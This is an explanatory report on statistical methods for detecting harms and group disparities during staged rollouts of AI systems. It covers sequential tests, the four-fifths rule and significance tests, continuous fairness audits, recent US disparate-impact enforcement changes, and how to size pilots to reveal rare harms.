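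The draft E20 guideline comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and the industry agree on common guidelines. It covers adaptive trials, whose plans allow changes in response to interim results. The ICH asks sponsors to justify each adaptive design and to specify beforehand how many times they will look at the results and when. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies objected to having to justify adaptive trials more than conventional ones, though the industry generally praised the draft.

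E20 was still a draft in mid-2026. The ICH endorsed it for consultation in June 2025, with comments due by 30 November 2025, according to the Swiss regulator Swissmedic's page *International Council for Harmonisation (ICH)*. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026) lists only one final guideline from the June 2026 assembly, an annex on good clinical practice. The ICH met again in Prague in November. A short notice on GMP Publishing's news page *ICH* lists a guideline on drug stability among those adopted there but does not mention E20, so its status after that meeting is uncertain.

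### Tests valid at any moment

Wald's test ends when the ratio reaches either boundary, but a rollout continues after a good result, and the developer may want to keep monitoring it. The developer may also want to stop for unplanned reasons, such as a competitor's launch or a worrying news story. Always-valid tests keep their false alarm rate no matter how often the developer checks the results or when it stops.

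One kind relies on e-values. An e-value is a number calculated from the data that averages at most 1 if there is no harm. It can be pictured as the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets, at fair odds, that the system is harmful. If the system is harmless, the gambler cannot expect to make a profit and will seldom become rich. For a series of e-values E₁, E₂, and so on, built up in this way,

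P(Eₙ ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α

For a 5 percent false alarm rate, the developer raises the alarm if the gambler's dollar ever grows to $20. The same kind of betting can test whether a system treats two groups equally.

Wald's likelihood ratio is an e-value. The threshold rises from 16 to 20 because the test no longer has a lower boundary, which would have ended some rollouts before they could produce a false alarm. If the rate has doubled, the test will eventually raise an alarm, after about 84,000 exposures on average. With a limit of 80,000 exposures, it will catch the doubling in about 62 percent of rollouts, compared with 73 percent for a single exact test at the end. But it will use only about 56,000 exposures on average, because many of the alarms come early.

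A confidence sequence gives the same protection to an estimate. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval has a 95 percent chance of containing the true value at one moment chosen in advance. A confidence sequence provides an interval after every exposure, with at least a 95 percent chance that all of them contain the true value. For normally distributed measurements with a known standard deviation σ, one version is

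average ± σ √{ [(n + ρ)/n²] × ln[(n + ρ)/(ρα²)] }

The developer chooses the constant ρ beforehand, according to when it most wants a precise estimate. Relative to an ordinary interval, this one is narrowest at about 8ρ exposures, where it is still 55 percent wider. Matching the ordinary interval's width therefore takes about 2.4 times as many exposures. Confidence sequences suit measures such as response time or session length, where the developer wants to know the size of a change as well as whether there is one. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) applies sequential tests to software releases to detect regressions, which are changes for the worse in a new version.

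### MaxSPRT

Wald's test requires the developer to name the size of the harm in advance, and a test tuned to a doubling reacts slowly to a tenfold increase. Martin Kulldorff and colleagues designed the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, for vaccine surveillance, where nobody knows how large a risk to expect. At each look, it uses whichever increased rate fits the data best. If the baseline rate predicts m bad outcomes so far and x have occurred, the logarithm of the ratio is

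ln LR = x ln(x/m) − (x − m) when x is greater than m, and otherwise 0

Choosing the best-fitting rate after seeing the data makes large likelihood ratios more common, so the threshold has to be higher. The threshold also depends on how long the surveillance will last. For a plan of up to 80,000 exposures with a baseline rate of 1 in 10,000, the likelihood ratio has to reach about 30 (a natural logarithm of about 3.41).

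The table shows how soon a given number of bad outcomes must occur to raise the alarm, again with a baseline rate of 1 in 10,000. The first two tests look for a doubling of that rate.

| Bad outcomes | Wald's test (ratio of 16) | Always-valid test (ratio of 20) | MaxSPRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Never | Never | Within 4,000 exposures |
| 5 | Within 6,900 | Within 4,700 | Within 11,800 |
| 10 | Within 41,600 | Within 39,400 | Within 38,400 |
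| 15 | Within 76,200 | Within 74,000 | Within 70,200 |

MaxSPRT reacts much sooner than the others to an early cluster of bad outcomes, which a severe fault would produce, but it needs slightly more evidence than they do later in the rollout. It catches a doubling within 80,000 exposures about 59 percent of the time, using about 52,000 exposures on average. It can be too sensitive at the start. In this example, a single bad outcome in the first 120 exposures would raise the alarm. A developer may therefore prefer to require a minimum number of cases before an alarm, which also allows a slightly lower threshold.

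### Watching many kinds of harm at once

A developer of a general-purpose assistant may watch for bad medical advice, financial losses, leaks of private data and many other harms. If the developer runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, a harmless system has a 64 percent chance of setting off at least one.

The simplest correction divides the 5 percent among the tests. Each of the 20 tests then gets 0.25 percent, and an e-value has to reach 400 instead of 20. Because the logarithm of the ratio grows steadily when a harm is real, raising the threshold 20-fold only about doubles the average number of exposures before an alarm, from about 84,000 to about 161,000 when the harm's rate has doubled. A developer could also divide the 5 percent unequally, giving the test for suicides a larger share than the test for billing errors.

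Adding all the harms together and testing the total is usually worse than testing each harm separately. If each of 20 harms has a baseline rate of 1 in 10,000 and one of them doubles, the total rises by only 5 percent. A test of the total would need about 1.3 million exposures to detect this with 80 percent power, while a separate test of the harm that doubled needs about 160,000, even after correcting for the 20 tests. Pooling people can hide a harm to a minority in the same way. A pooled test is better only when a fault raises many of the rates together.

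A developer that can investigate several alarms may accept a few false ones if they are a small share of the total. The e-BH procedure, which adapts a method by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg to e-values, limits the expected share of alarms that are false to 5 percent. With 20 harms, a lone alarm still needs an e-value of 400, but if five harms each have an e-value of 80 or more, the developer can raise the alarm for all five. The procedure works even when the harms are related, as they usually are when one fault causes several.

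None of these corrections helps with a harm that nobody thought to list. If the developer notices a strange cluster of complaints and tests it on the same data, the false alarm rate no longer holds, because any other cluster would also have attracted attention. The developer can define the new harm and begin a fresh test on later exposures, but this allows further harm if the suspicion is right. For a serious injury, pausing the rollout while people read the complaints would be more sensible.

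### What faster testing cannot do

A sequential test reduces the number of exposures that occur after evidence of a harm begins to arrive, but it does not shorten the detection lag. According to the FDA draft, adaptive designs may be unsuitable when patients enrol quickly compared with the time needed to observe the outcome, and many rollouts have this problem. With 100,000 exposures a day and a lag of ten days, another million exposures occur before the developer can react, so the roughly 30,000 that Wald's test avoids make little difference. Missed reports also lengthen a sequential test as much as an ordinary one.

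These tests also cannot detect a harm so rare that it has not yet occurred. If a harm affects one user in a million and never happens without the system, there is a 95 percent chance that the first 50,000 exposures produce no cases, however often the developer checks the results.

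## Testing whether a harm falls unequally between groups

A harm is disparate if it is more frequent or more severe in one group than in others, and a test that pools all users can miss it. Employment lawyers and psychologists in the United States have tested for unequal outcomes for half a century, often with very small samples. Developers who check AI systems for bias have adopted many of their calculations.

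### The four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids US employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the ban also covers requirements that exclude one group disproportionately and have too little to do with the job, even if the employer meant no harm. Lawyers call this disparate impact, or adverse impact. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted a common measure of it in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

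The impact ratio compares groups by dividing one group's rate of favourable decisions by the rate of the most favoured group. In an example from the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines, an employer hires 60 percent of white applicants, 51 percent of Black applicants (an impact ratio of 0.85), 48 percent of Hispanic applicants (0.80) and 45 percent of American Indian applicants (0.75). Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Only the ratio for American Indian applicants is below 0.8 in this example.

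Raghavan and Kim (2026) object that people who test algorithms often treat the four-fifths threshold as the measure of legal compliance, although it is not a legal rule. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) allows exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference may count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. If an employer hires three of 20 men and one of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, but the EEOC would not act on four hires alone. The agency also considers whether one different decision would reverse the result. Suppose 16 of 80 white applicants and three of 20 Black applicants get jobs, a ratio of 0.75. If one of the jobs that went to white applicants had gone to a Black applicant instead, the Black hiring rate would have been 20 percent and the white rate 18.75 percent.

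The ratio can hide large differences in rare harms because it compares the share of each group that fared well. In an EEOC example, a ban on applicants with arrest records excludes 10 percent of Hispanic applicants and 4 percent of white applicants. The pass rates are 90 and 96 percent, a ratio of 0.94, yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be excluded. If an AI system harms one in 100 people in one group and one in 1,000 among everyone else, the ratio of unharmed people is 0.99. A developer looking for injuries should compare injury rates, which in this case differ tenfold.

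### Significance tests

The four-fifths rule takes no account of chance. Courts have mostly used a different method for that since 1977, when the Supreme Court remarked in two cases that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make chance an unlikely explanation. For approval rates p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, and an overall approval rate p̄, the number of standard deviations is

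z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

If 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants get jobs, the rates are 60 and 30 percent, a difference of 3.1 standard deviations (z = 3.1). A threshold of two standard deviations gives a two-sided false alarm rate of just under 5 percent. Courts have accepted the 5 percent level, according to the consultancy Analysis Group.

The formula is an approximation that becomes unreliable in very small samples. Fisher's exact test instead counts the possible outcomes. In the example with four hires from 20 men and ten women, at most one woman is chosen in 59 percent of the 27,405 possible selections, so one woman among four hires is unremarkable. Even the selections with no women make up 18 percent of the total, so no result from four hires could have been significant evidence against the employer, however biased it was. DCI Consulting, which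 advises employers, says the federal office that supervised government contractors used Fisher's test for samples under 30 with fewer than five people in each subgroup.

### A pilot with 50 minority applicants

Suppose a lender tries an AI system on 1,000 loan applicants, 50 of whom belong to a minority. The system's true approval rates are 60 percent for the majority and 45 percent for the minority, so the true impact ratio is 0.75.

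In a pilot of this size, the observed gap must be at least about 14 percentage points to be statistically significant in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. The true gap is 15 points, so the pilot's power, or its chance of detecting the gap, is about 56 percent. Adding majority applicants would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 50 minority applicants. To reach 80 percent power, the lender needs about 1,790 applicants, including 89 from the minority. Even with an unlimited number of majority applicants, it would need 85 from the minority. If the two groups were the same size, 346 applicants in all would be enough.

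It is just as easy to make the opposite error and find a disparity that doesn't exist. Suppose the lender is much stricter and the system approves 10 percent of applicants in both groups. The lender should expect five approvals among the 50 minority applicants. If the majority's observed rate is exactly 10 percent, three or fewer minority approvals will put the ratio below 0.8, and this happens by chance one time in four. The majority's rate also varies a little, and when it exceeds 10 percent, four minority approvals are too few as well, which raises the chance to about one in three. The minority's rate may also be much higher than the majority's by chance, so the rule would indicate adverse impact against one group or the other in about 60 percent of these pilots.

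The table shows how often each method would indicate adverse impact against the minority.

| True approval rates (majority, minority) | Four-fifths rule | Two-sided 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60% | 5% | 3% |
| 60%, 45% | 66% | 56% |
| 10%, 10% | 34% | 1% |
| 10%, 5% | 82% | 13% |

At low approval rates, the two methods tend to err in opposite directions. The significance test hardly ever flags a fair system, but in 87 percent of pilots it misses a system that halves the minority's chance of approval. The four-fifths rule catches most such systems but also flags a third of the fair ones. More data reduces these errors only slowly. With ten times as many applicants and true approval rates of 10 percent in both groups, the ratio of the minority's observed approval rate to the majority's would still fall below 0.8 about 7 percent of the time.

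Simulations by industrial psychologists found the same weaknesses. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, simulated employers that hire in two steps, such as a test followed by an interview, and drew both groups of applicants from identical populations. The four-fifths rule often indicated adverse impact anyway. Also requiring a statistically significant result made these false alarms rarer, but any extra requirement makes real bias easier to miss.

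Collins and Morris (2008), in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, compared several significance tests and concluded that low power limited the value of all of them in small samples. The two-standard-deviation test did reasonably well except in extremely small samples. They advised against Fisher's test, the usual choice for small samples, because its false alarm rate falls well below the stated level, which reduces its power. In the loan pilot, Fisher's test has a power of about 50 percent. Biddle and Morris (2011), in *Using Lancaster's Mid-P Correction to the Fisher's Exact Test*, favour a version that counts only half the probability of the outcome that occurred, which recovers some of the lost power.

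### Why differences between groups need more data

The loan pilot can show that approval rates differ, but not that the AI system is responsible. Human loan officers may have approved applicants at the same rates, 60 percent for the majority and 45 percent for the minority. To measure how much the system changes the gap, the lender has to randomly assign applicants in each group to the system or the old procedure, then compare the system's effect on approval rates in the two groups.

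This comparison takes far more people than measuring the average effect. Suppose N people are divided equally between the system and the old procedure, and write σ² for the variance of the outcome. The variance of the estimated average effect is

σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

Now divide the same people into two groups of equal size. Each group's effect rests on half as many people, so its variance is 8σ²/N, and the difference between the two effects has a variance of

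8σ²/N + 8σ²/N = 16σ²/N

The estimated difference between groups has four times the variance of the estimated average effect, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many people. Detecting a difference half as large takes 16 times as many, because halving the difference quadruples the required sample again. The statistician Andrew Gelman has popularised the figure of 16 as a warning to researchers who plan a study around an average effect and then search it for differences between groups.

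The bill-paying assistant from the first section has a fault that makes another 10 in every 1,000 users miss a payment, on top of a baseline of 10. Detecting this increase with 80 percent power in a one-sided 5 percent test takes about 3,650 people, half of them without the assistant. If the fault adds 5 missed payments per 1,000 users in one half of the population and 15 in the other, detecting the difference between the halves takes about 14,600 people, four times as many.

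Those figures are for groups of equal size. If one group makes up a share s of the people, the multiplier is 1/s + 1/(1 − s) instead of four. For a 5 percent minority, it is 21 if the difference between groups is as large as the average effect, and 84 if the difference is half as large. A developer can lower the multiplier by recruiting extra people from the minority, but this also exposes more of them to the fault.

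When the baseline rate is zero, the developer can test for unequal harm by checking which groups the victims belong to. If a harm affects only a 5 percent minority, the first two victims will both belong to it, which would happen only once in 400 times if the harm fell equally on everyone. If the harm is ten times as common in the minority as elsewhere, a dozen cases will usually be enough to show it. If it is only twice as common, the minority will make up 9.5 percent of the victims, and detecting the difference takes about 200 cases. Detecting a doubled risk between two groups of equal size takes nearly 60. Each case is an injured person, so a developer that waits for proof of a doubled risk to a 5 percent minority will have harmed about 200 people.

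Whether a harm is unequal can also depend on whether it is measured as a relative or an absolute increase. Suppose 10 in 1,000 people in one group and 20 in 1,000 in another miss a payment without the assistant, and the assistant doubles both rates. The relative risk is the same in each group, but the assistant causes 10 extra missed payments per 1,000 people in the first group and 20 in the second. The absolute increase is usually the better measure for deciding whether to widen a rollout because it counts the additional people harmed. The developer should choose the measure beforehand, since it could otherwise pick whichever makes the system look fairer.

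### Crossed groups

A system can approve men and women at the same rate, and Black and white applicants at the same rate, and still disadvantage a group defined by both sex and race. Suppose four groups of equal size apply for loans, and the system approves 70 percent of white men and Black women but 50 percent of white women and Black men. The approval rate is 60 percent for each sex and each race, so the impact ratios for sex and race are both 1. Across the four groups, the lowest impact ratio is 50/70, or 0.71.

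The Guidelines do not require employers to compare groups defined by both race and sex. The EEOC reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex was unlikely to have one against a subgroup. Results from AI systems give reason to doubt this. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The error rate was as high as 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men.

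Crossing groups makes each of them smaller. If half the minority group in the loan pilot are women, the lender has only 25 minority women to study. Crossing also increases the number of comparisons, which especially affects the lowest impact ratio because it compares the groups with the lowest and highest observed approval rates. If 14 groups of 100 people all have a true approval rate of 30 percent, the highest observed rate will typically be about 38 percent and the lowest about 22 percent by chance. A fair system will therefore typically have a lowest ratio of about 0.6.

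Kristian Lum, Yunfeng Zhang and Amanda Bower showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) that common summaries of the disparity among many groups are too high on average, because sampling noise looks like disparity. They proposed a correction that subtracts the noise. John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès showed in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) how to calculate limits on each group's disparity that hold for all the groups at once. An auditor can then search for the worst-treated group without mistaking chance for bias, but the limits for a group of 25 people will still be very wide.

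### Missing demographic data

Many developers do not know the race, sex or age of their users. They can ask, but some people will decline. If 60 percent of applicants in the loan pilot answer, the lender can identify only 30 minority applicants, and the test's power falls from 56 to about 37 percent. The result may also be misleading if the people who decline fare differently from those who answer.

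Alternatively, the lender can guess group membership from names and addresses, but wrong guesses tend to hide a disparity. Suppose its method correctly identifies 80 percent of the minority and wrongly places 5 percent of the majority in it. Because the majority is 19 times as large, the group labeled as the minority contains 40 real members and about 48 other people. The measured approval rate for this group is 53 percent, which raises the measured impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.89, and the system passes the four-fifths rule. The power of the significance test falls to about 23 percent.

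This calculation assumes that wrong guesses are unrelated to loan approval. Guessing from addresses breaks that assumption if people in richer districts are more likely both to get loans and to be classified as members of the majority. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), by Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues, showed that the error can then go in either direction. A lender can reduce the problem by collecting reliable answers from a random subset of applicants and using them to measure how the guesses go wrong.

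### Audits that run continuously

All these tests assume the data is analyzed only once. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023), by Ben Chugg, Santiago Cortes-Gomez, Bryan Wilder and Aaditya Ramdas, adapts the previous section's betting method to test for differences between groups, so an auditor can run the test after every decision.

In the simplest version, the auditor takes one majority and one minority applicant at a time. Write Y for the majority applicant's result and X for the minority applicant's, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Before seeing them, the gambler chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1, and the pair then multiplies the gambler's money by

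1 + λ(Y − X)

If the approval rates are equal, Y − X averages zero, so the bet is fair. If the system favours the majority, the auditor's money tends to grow, and the auditor raises the alarm when it reaches $20, as before. With a negative stake, the auditor would be betting that the system favours the minority.

With approval rates of 60 and 45 percent, the best stake is 0.29 and the alarm comes after about 140 pairs on average. Pairing wastes most of the majority's data, though. If the auditor compares each minority applicant with the average result of 19 majority applicants, the best stake is larger and the alarm comes after a little over 70 minority applicants. A pilot with 50 minority applicants would still end without an alarm about half the time. But the gambler keeps the winnings when the rollout widens, so weak evidence from one stage counts in the next. A lender that ran a new ordinary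 test at each stage would discard that evidence.

Nobody knows the best stake in advance, so Chugg and colleagues adjust it as results arrive, which makes the test take somewhat longer. Their method also allows the model or the population to change during the audit. Auditors can sample groups at different rates, as long as they know each person's chance of being chosen, which lets them use data collected for another purpose.

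An audit that runs indefinitely will eventually flag any difference, even one too small to matter. The auditor can avoid this by testing whether the ratio is below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, using 0.8Y − X in place of Y − X. But proving a violation of that rule needs far more data than proving that some difference exists. If the true ratio is 0.75, which is close to the threshold, even an ordinary test would need about 1,750 minority applicants, or 35,000 people in the lender's population, for 80 percent power.

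An auditor that can query the model directly may not need to wait for real applicants. Tom Yan and Chicheng Zhang's *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) studies how to choose queries so that fewer are needed to estimate a gap in approval rates. Querying the model exposes no one to harm, but it shows only what the model decides, not what happens to people afterwards.

### How the rules treat small groups

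The federal Guidelines require employers to work out the impact each year for every group that makes up at least 2 percent of the local labour force or of the relevant workforce. For smaller groups, employers need only keep records. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the Code of Federal Regulations lets the agencies consider results over a longer period, or from the same procedure used elsewhere. A developer could pool data across the stages of a rollout, provided the system and the people are similar enough from one stage to the next. If an employer has failed to keep records and employs unusually few members of a group, the agencies may also infer adverse impact.

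New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires automated tools that substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions to have had an independent bias audit within the past year. Unlike the federal Guidelines, it covers crossed groups. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, which makes 14 crossed groups. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but must explain why and publish the group's size and selection rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool cannot fail the audit. If an employer has too little past data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The city does not accept guessed demographic data, and the published summary must state how many people fell into an unknown category.

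A 2 percent limit is easy to apply, but statistical reliability depends on the number of people in a group, not their share of the total. With 200 applicants, an auditor would have to calculate a ratio for a group of four. With a million, the auditor could omit a group of 19,000, even though that is enough people to detect a gap of about one percentage point. For a rollout, a minimum number of people or of expected harms would make more sense. Groups too small to assess in the first stage could then be assessed as the rollout widened.

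### US enforcement since April 2025

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law, the law behind these methods. In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The Justice Department dropped the doctrine from its rules for recipients of federal funds that December. The Education Department made a similar change for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also abandoned such cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

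The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel made the most direct challenge to the Guidelines on 9 June 2026, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal results whatever their likely intent, which pushes employers to make decisions by race. In its view, an employer needs only a rational business reason for a practice, and the person suing must prove that the particular practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause less of it. The office still accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination.

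The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed the Guidelines from its own hiring rules. The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the EEOC planned to rescind them in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The EEOC appears not to have issued a final rule by early December.

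Disparate impact would remain law after rescission because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, and the National Law Review notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring cases. An opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel guides the executive branch but does not bind the courts. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that employers are still unsure whether to keep testing, since a test that finds a disparity may pressure them to act on race.

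The changes may also leave less data to test. The EEOC (2026) has proposed ending the annual reports in which larger employers list their staff by race and sex. These reports cover only current employees, so they can't be used to test how a hiring tool treats applicants. A separate plan to drop the requirement to keep selection records by race, sex and ethnicity matters more here, because impact ratios are calculated from those records.

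### Choosing between a ratio and a test

The EEOC defends the four-fifths rule because a significance test will probably fail to confirm even a large real difference when an employer makes few selections. The rule's ratio of selection rates also measures how large a difference is, which a significance test does not. With a million loan decisions and a 5 percent minority, the difference between approval rates of 60 and 59.5 percent would be statistically significant, although their ratio is 0.99. IPMA-HR, an association of public-sector personnel managers, makes the same objection to significance tests and adds that two experts can calculate different z values from the same data. The ratio is easier to check, though *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) found many ambiguities in how people define and use it.

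The case for significance tests is that a ratio from a small sample may be mostly noise. A lender that investigated every ratio below 0.8 in pilots with 10 percent approval would spend much of its time on fair systems, and might begin to ignore low ratios. A ratio also depends on whether one counts the people who passed or those who failed, as the arrest-record example showed, while the standard deviation test gives the same answer either way.

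A confidence interval gives both the size of a gap and its uncertainty. If the loan pilot's observed rates matched the true rates, the 95 percent interval for the gap would run from about 1 to 29 percentage points. That is too wide to distinguish a trivial disparity from a severe one, and it would be reckless to justify widening the rollout by saying the gap was barely significant.

A developer can also require the data to show that the impact ratio is above 0.8 before widening a rollout. If the true approval rate is 60 percent for both groups, a test with 80 percent power and a 5 percent risk of wrongly passing a system whose ratio is exactly 0.8 needs about 106 minority applicants, or 2,100 people in all. If the true rate is 10 percent for both groups, the test needs about 1,440 minority applicants, or 29,000 people in all.

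## How large the first stage should be and how fast to widen it

The sample sizes calculated so far depend on the harm a developer wants to detect, but not on how many people will use the system afterwards. A fault in a system with 10 million eventual users does far more damage than the same fault in a system with 10,000, which is a reason to test the larger system on more people. Developers can use decision theory to account for these later users, by choosing the test size with the best expected result for the people in the test and those who come after them combined.

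### The square-root rule

Suppose N patients will each receive either a new treatment or an old one with a known success rate. A trial gives the new treatment to n of them, and the other N − n then get whichever treatment looks better. A larger trial makes that choice more reliable, but it also gives more people a treatment that may be worse. Cheng, Su and Berry showed in 2003 that when N is large and each outcome is a success or a failure, the best n is proportional to the square root of N. If N is a hundred times as large, the trial should be about ten times as large. *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* (Stallard, Miller and colleagues, 2016) extended the result to other outcomes, such as counts of infections, and to other measures of benefit, such as financial gain.

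For a success-or-failure outcome, the formula is

n = √[N × v × f / (2G)]

Here v is the variance of one patient's outcome when the two treatments are equally good. The prior density f measures how plausible it was beforehand that they are equally good. G is the average benefit a trial patient gives up by receiving the new treatment instead of the better of the two.

Say the old treatment works half the time, and the new one could have any success rate from 0 to 100 percent with equal probability. Then v is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and f is 1. A doctor who always knew the better treatment would have an average success rate of 62.5 percent, while the new treatment alone averages 50 percent, so G is 0.125. The formula becomes

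n = √[N × 0.25 / 0.25] = √N

The best trial size is therefore 1,000 people when a million will use the treatment. The formula is an approximation for large populations, but it also works well for small ones. For a population of 100 patients, it gives a trial of ten, and Stallard and colleagues report an exact answer of nine.

The square root comes from minimizing the sum of two losses. Each trial patient loses an eighth of a success on average, so a trial of n patients loses n/8 successes. A wrong choice after the trial is likely only if the treatments are nearly equal, and the average loss from such mistakes is about 1/(8n) per later patient, or N/(8n) in total. For a million people, the two losses add up to 250 successes with a trial of 1,000, and to about 1,260 with a trial of either 100 or 10,000. Halving or doubling the best size matters little, since the total is about 310 with a trial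 of either 500 or 2,000.

The rule describes how the best size grows with the population, but the size also depends on the outcome. In one example, Stallard and colleagues consider a vaccine against Hib, a bacterium that causes meningitis, for the 108,000 Navajo children expected to be born over 20 years. They assume beforehand that about 0.5 percent of vaccinated children and 0.75 percent of unvaccinated children would fall ill. The best trial vaccinates 3,162 children and gives 1,585 a placebo, a total of about 14 times the square root of the population.

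A trial designed this way leads to adopting whichever option looks better, however small the difference. In another of their examples, if a drug merely breaks even, a trial of 102 patients would result in a recommendation to use it 39 percent of the time. Such a mistake causes no loss in the model, but a drug regulator would not accept it.

The rule can make a trial far too small to detect rare harms. A trial of 1,000 people has less than a 10 percent chance of containing even one case of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000. The example above assumed that the new treatment's success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, so the expected gap between the treatments was 25 percentage points, and a thousand people are plenty to reveal a gap of that size. With a gap of 1 in 10,000, at most 100 successes would be lost among a million people, fewer than the 125 expected to be lost in the trial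 itself. Ignoring so small a gap is reasonable if every failure counts the same, but not if the rare failures are deaths and the successes are minor conveniences. The formula has no separate term for severity, because it assumes that the benefit to a patient depends only on the treatment's average outcome. A developer would have to build severity into the measure of benefit.

### A pilot that has to reveal a rare harm

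A simple model, which is not a published result, gives the best size for a single pilot that must reveal a rare harm. Suppose the system harms each user with probability p, the harm never happens without the system, and anyone would recognise it. The developer gives the system to n people and sees the results only when the pilot ends. If there has been any harm, it withdraws the system. Otherwise it releases the system to the other N − n people and never withdraws it. The expected number of people harmed is

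H = pn + p(N − n)(1 − p)^n ≈ pn + p(N − n)e^(−pn)

The first term counts harms in the pilot. The second counts harms after it, multiplied by the chance that the pilot revealed nothing. H is smallest where its derivative with respect to n is zero:

p − p × e^(−pn) × [1 + p(N − n)] = 0

Rearranging gives

n = ln(1 + p(N − n)) / p

Because n appears on both sides of the equation, the developer has to start with a guess and repeat the calculation. For a million users and a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, starting with n = 0 on the right gives 46,152, putting that back in gives 45,684, and the answer settles at about 45,700. A pilot of this size has a 99 percent chance of revealing the harm. The expected number of people harmed is 5.6, including 4.6 in the pilot. A pilot of 1,000 would raise the expected total to 90, with nearly all the harm occurring after the pilot. A pilot of 100,000 would raise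 it to ten, because about that many people would be harmed in the pilot itself.

The best pilot size grows much more slowly than the square root of the population. Raising the number of eventual users from one million to 100 million only doubles it, to about 92,000, because a pilot of that size is already almost certain to reveal the harm.

The developer does not know p, however, and the best size depends on it heavily. This table is again for a million users.

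| Harm rate | Best pilot | Expected harms with the best pilot | With a pilot of 46,000 | With no pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6,900 | 7.9 | 46 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 218,000 | 3.1 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 443,000 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1 |

A pilot is of little use for the rarest harm, because it would have to include nearly half the population and would prevent only about one harm in five.

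The pilot should also be larger when some harms go unreported. If the developer hears of only a tenth of harms, the best pilot size for a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people grows from 46,000 to 218,000 people, and the expected number of harms rises from 5.6 to about 31.

The model leaves out the benefits that people lose while they wait. If the pilot lasts a month whatever its size, everyone outside it goes without a useful system for that month, which favors a larger or shorter pilot. The model also leaves out false alarms. If the same injury happened to 1 in 10,000 people without the system, a pilot of 46,000 people would almost always contain a case, and the developer would withdraw nearly every harmless system it tested.

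Waiting until the end of the pilot also leads to more harm, since a developer that could stop at the first harm would cause about one instead of 5.6. The formula is therefore most useful for harms that take time to appear.

### Near-optimal trials and the rule of thirds

A trial's designers can ask how large it must be to make the expected loss from a wrong choice acceptably small, rather than look for the best possible size. Manski and Tetenov (2019), in *Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment*, measure this loss, or regret, by multiplying the probability of choosing the worse treatment by the welfare patients lose as a result. A high chance of error is therefore acceptable only if the treatments are almost equally good. A conventional test fixes its false alarm rate at 5 percent, however much harm a mistake would do.

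Manski and Tetenov apply this to MSLT-II, a trial in melanoma patients that compared surgery to remove lymph nodes with monitoring the nodes by ultrasound. The investigators assigned 971 patients to surgery and 968 to monitoring, to have 83 percent power to detect a difference of 5 percentage points in three-year survival. That left a 17 percent chance of missing a loss of 0.05, a regret of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085, which Manski and Tetenov take as the limit. They also count the main side effect of surgery, a chronic swelling, as a loss of a fifth of a patient's welfare. If doctors choose the treatment with the higher average welfare in the trial, 244 patients per group are enough to keep the regret below 0.0085, whatever the true rates of survival and swelling.

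This requires about three quarters fewer patients, but a limit of 0.0085 would allow a treatment to kill an extra 85 people in every 10,000. For a harm that affects 1 in 10,000, even a trial with no patients would meet that limit. A developer concerned about such harms would need a much lower one. Because regret falls only with the square root of the trial's size, a limit ten times as strict would require about 24,400 patients per group. Unlike most calculations of trial size, the method weighs side effects by severity, but it maximises average welfare, and the size of the eventual population does not affect the trial size it recommends.

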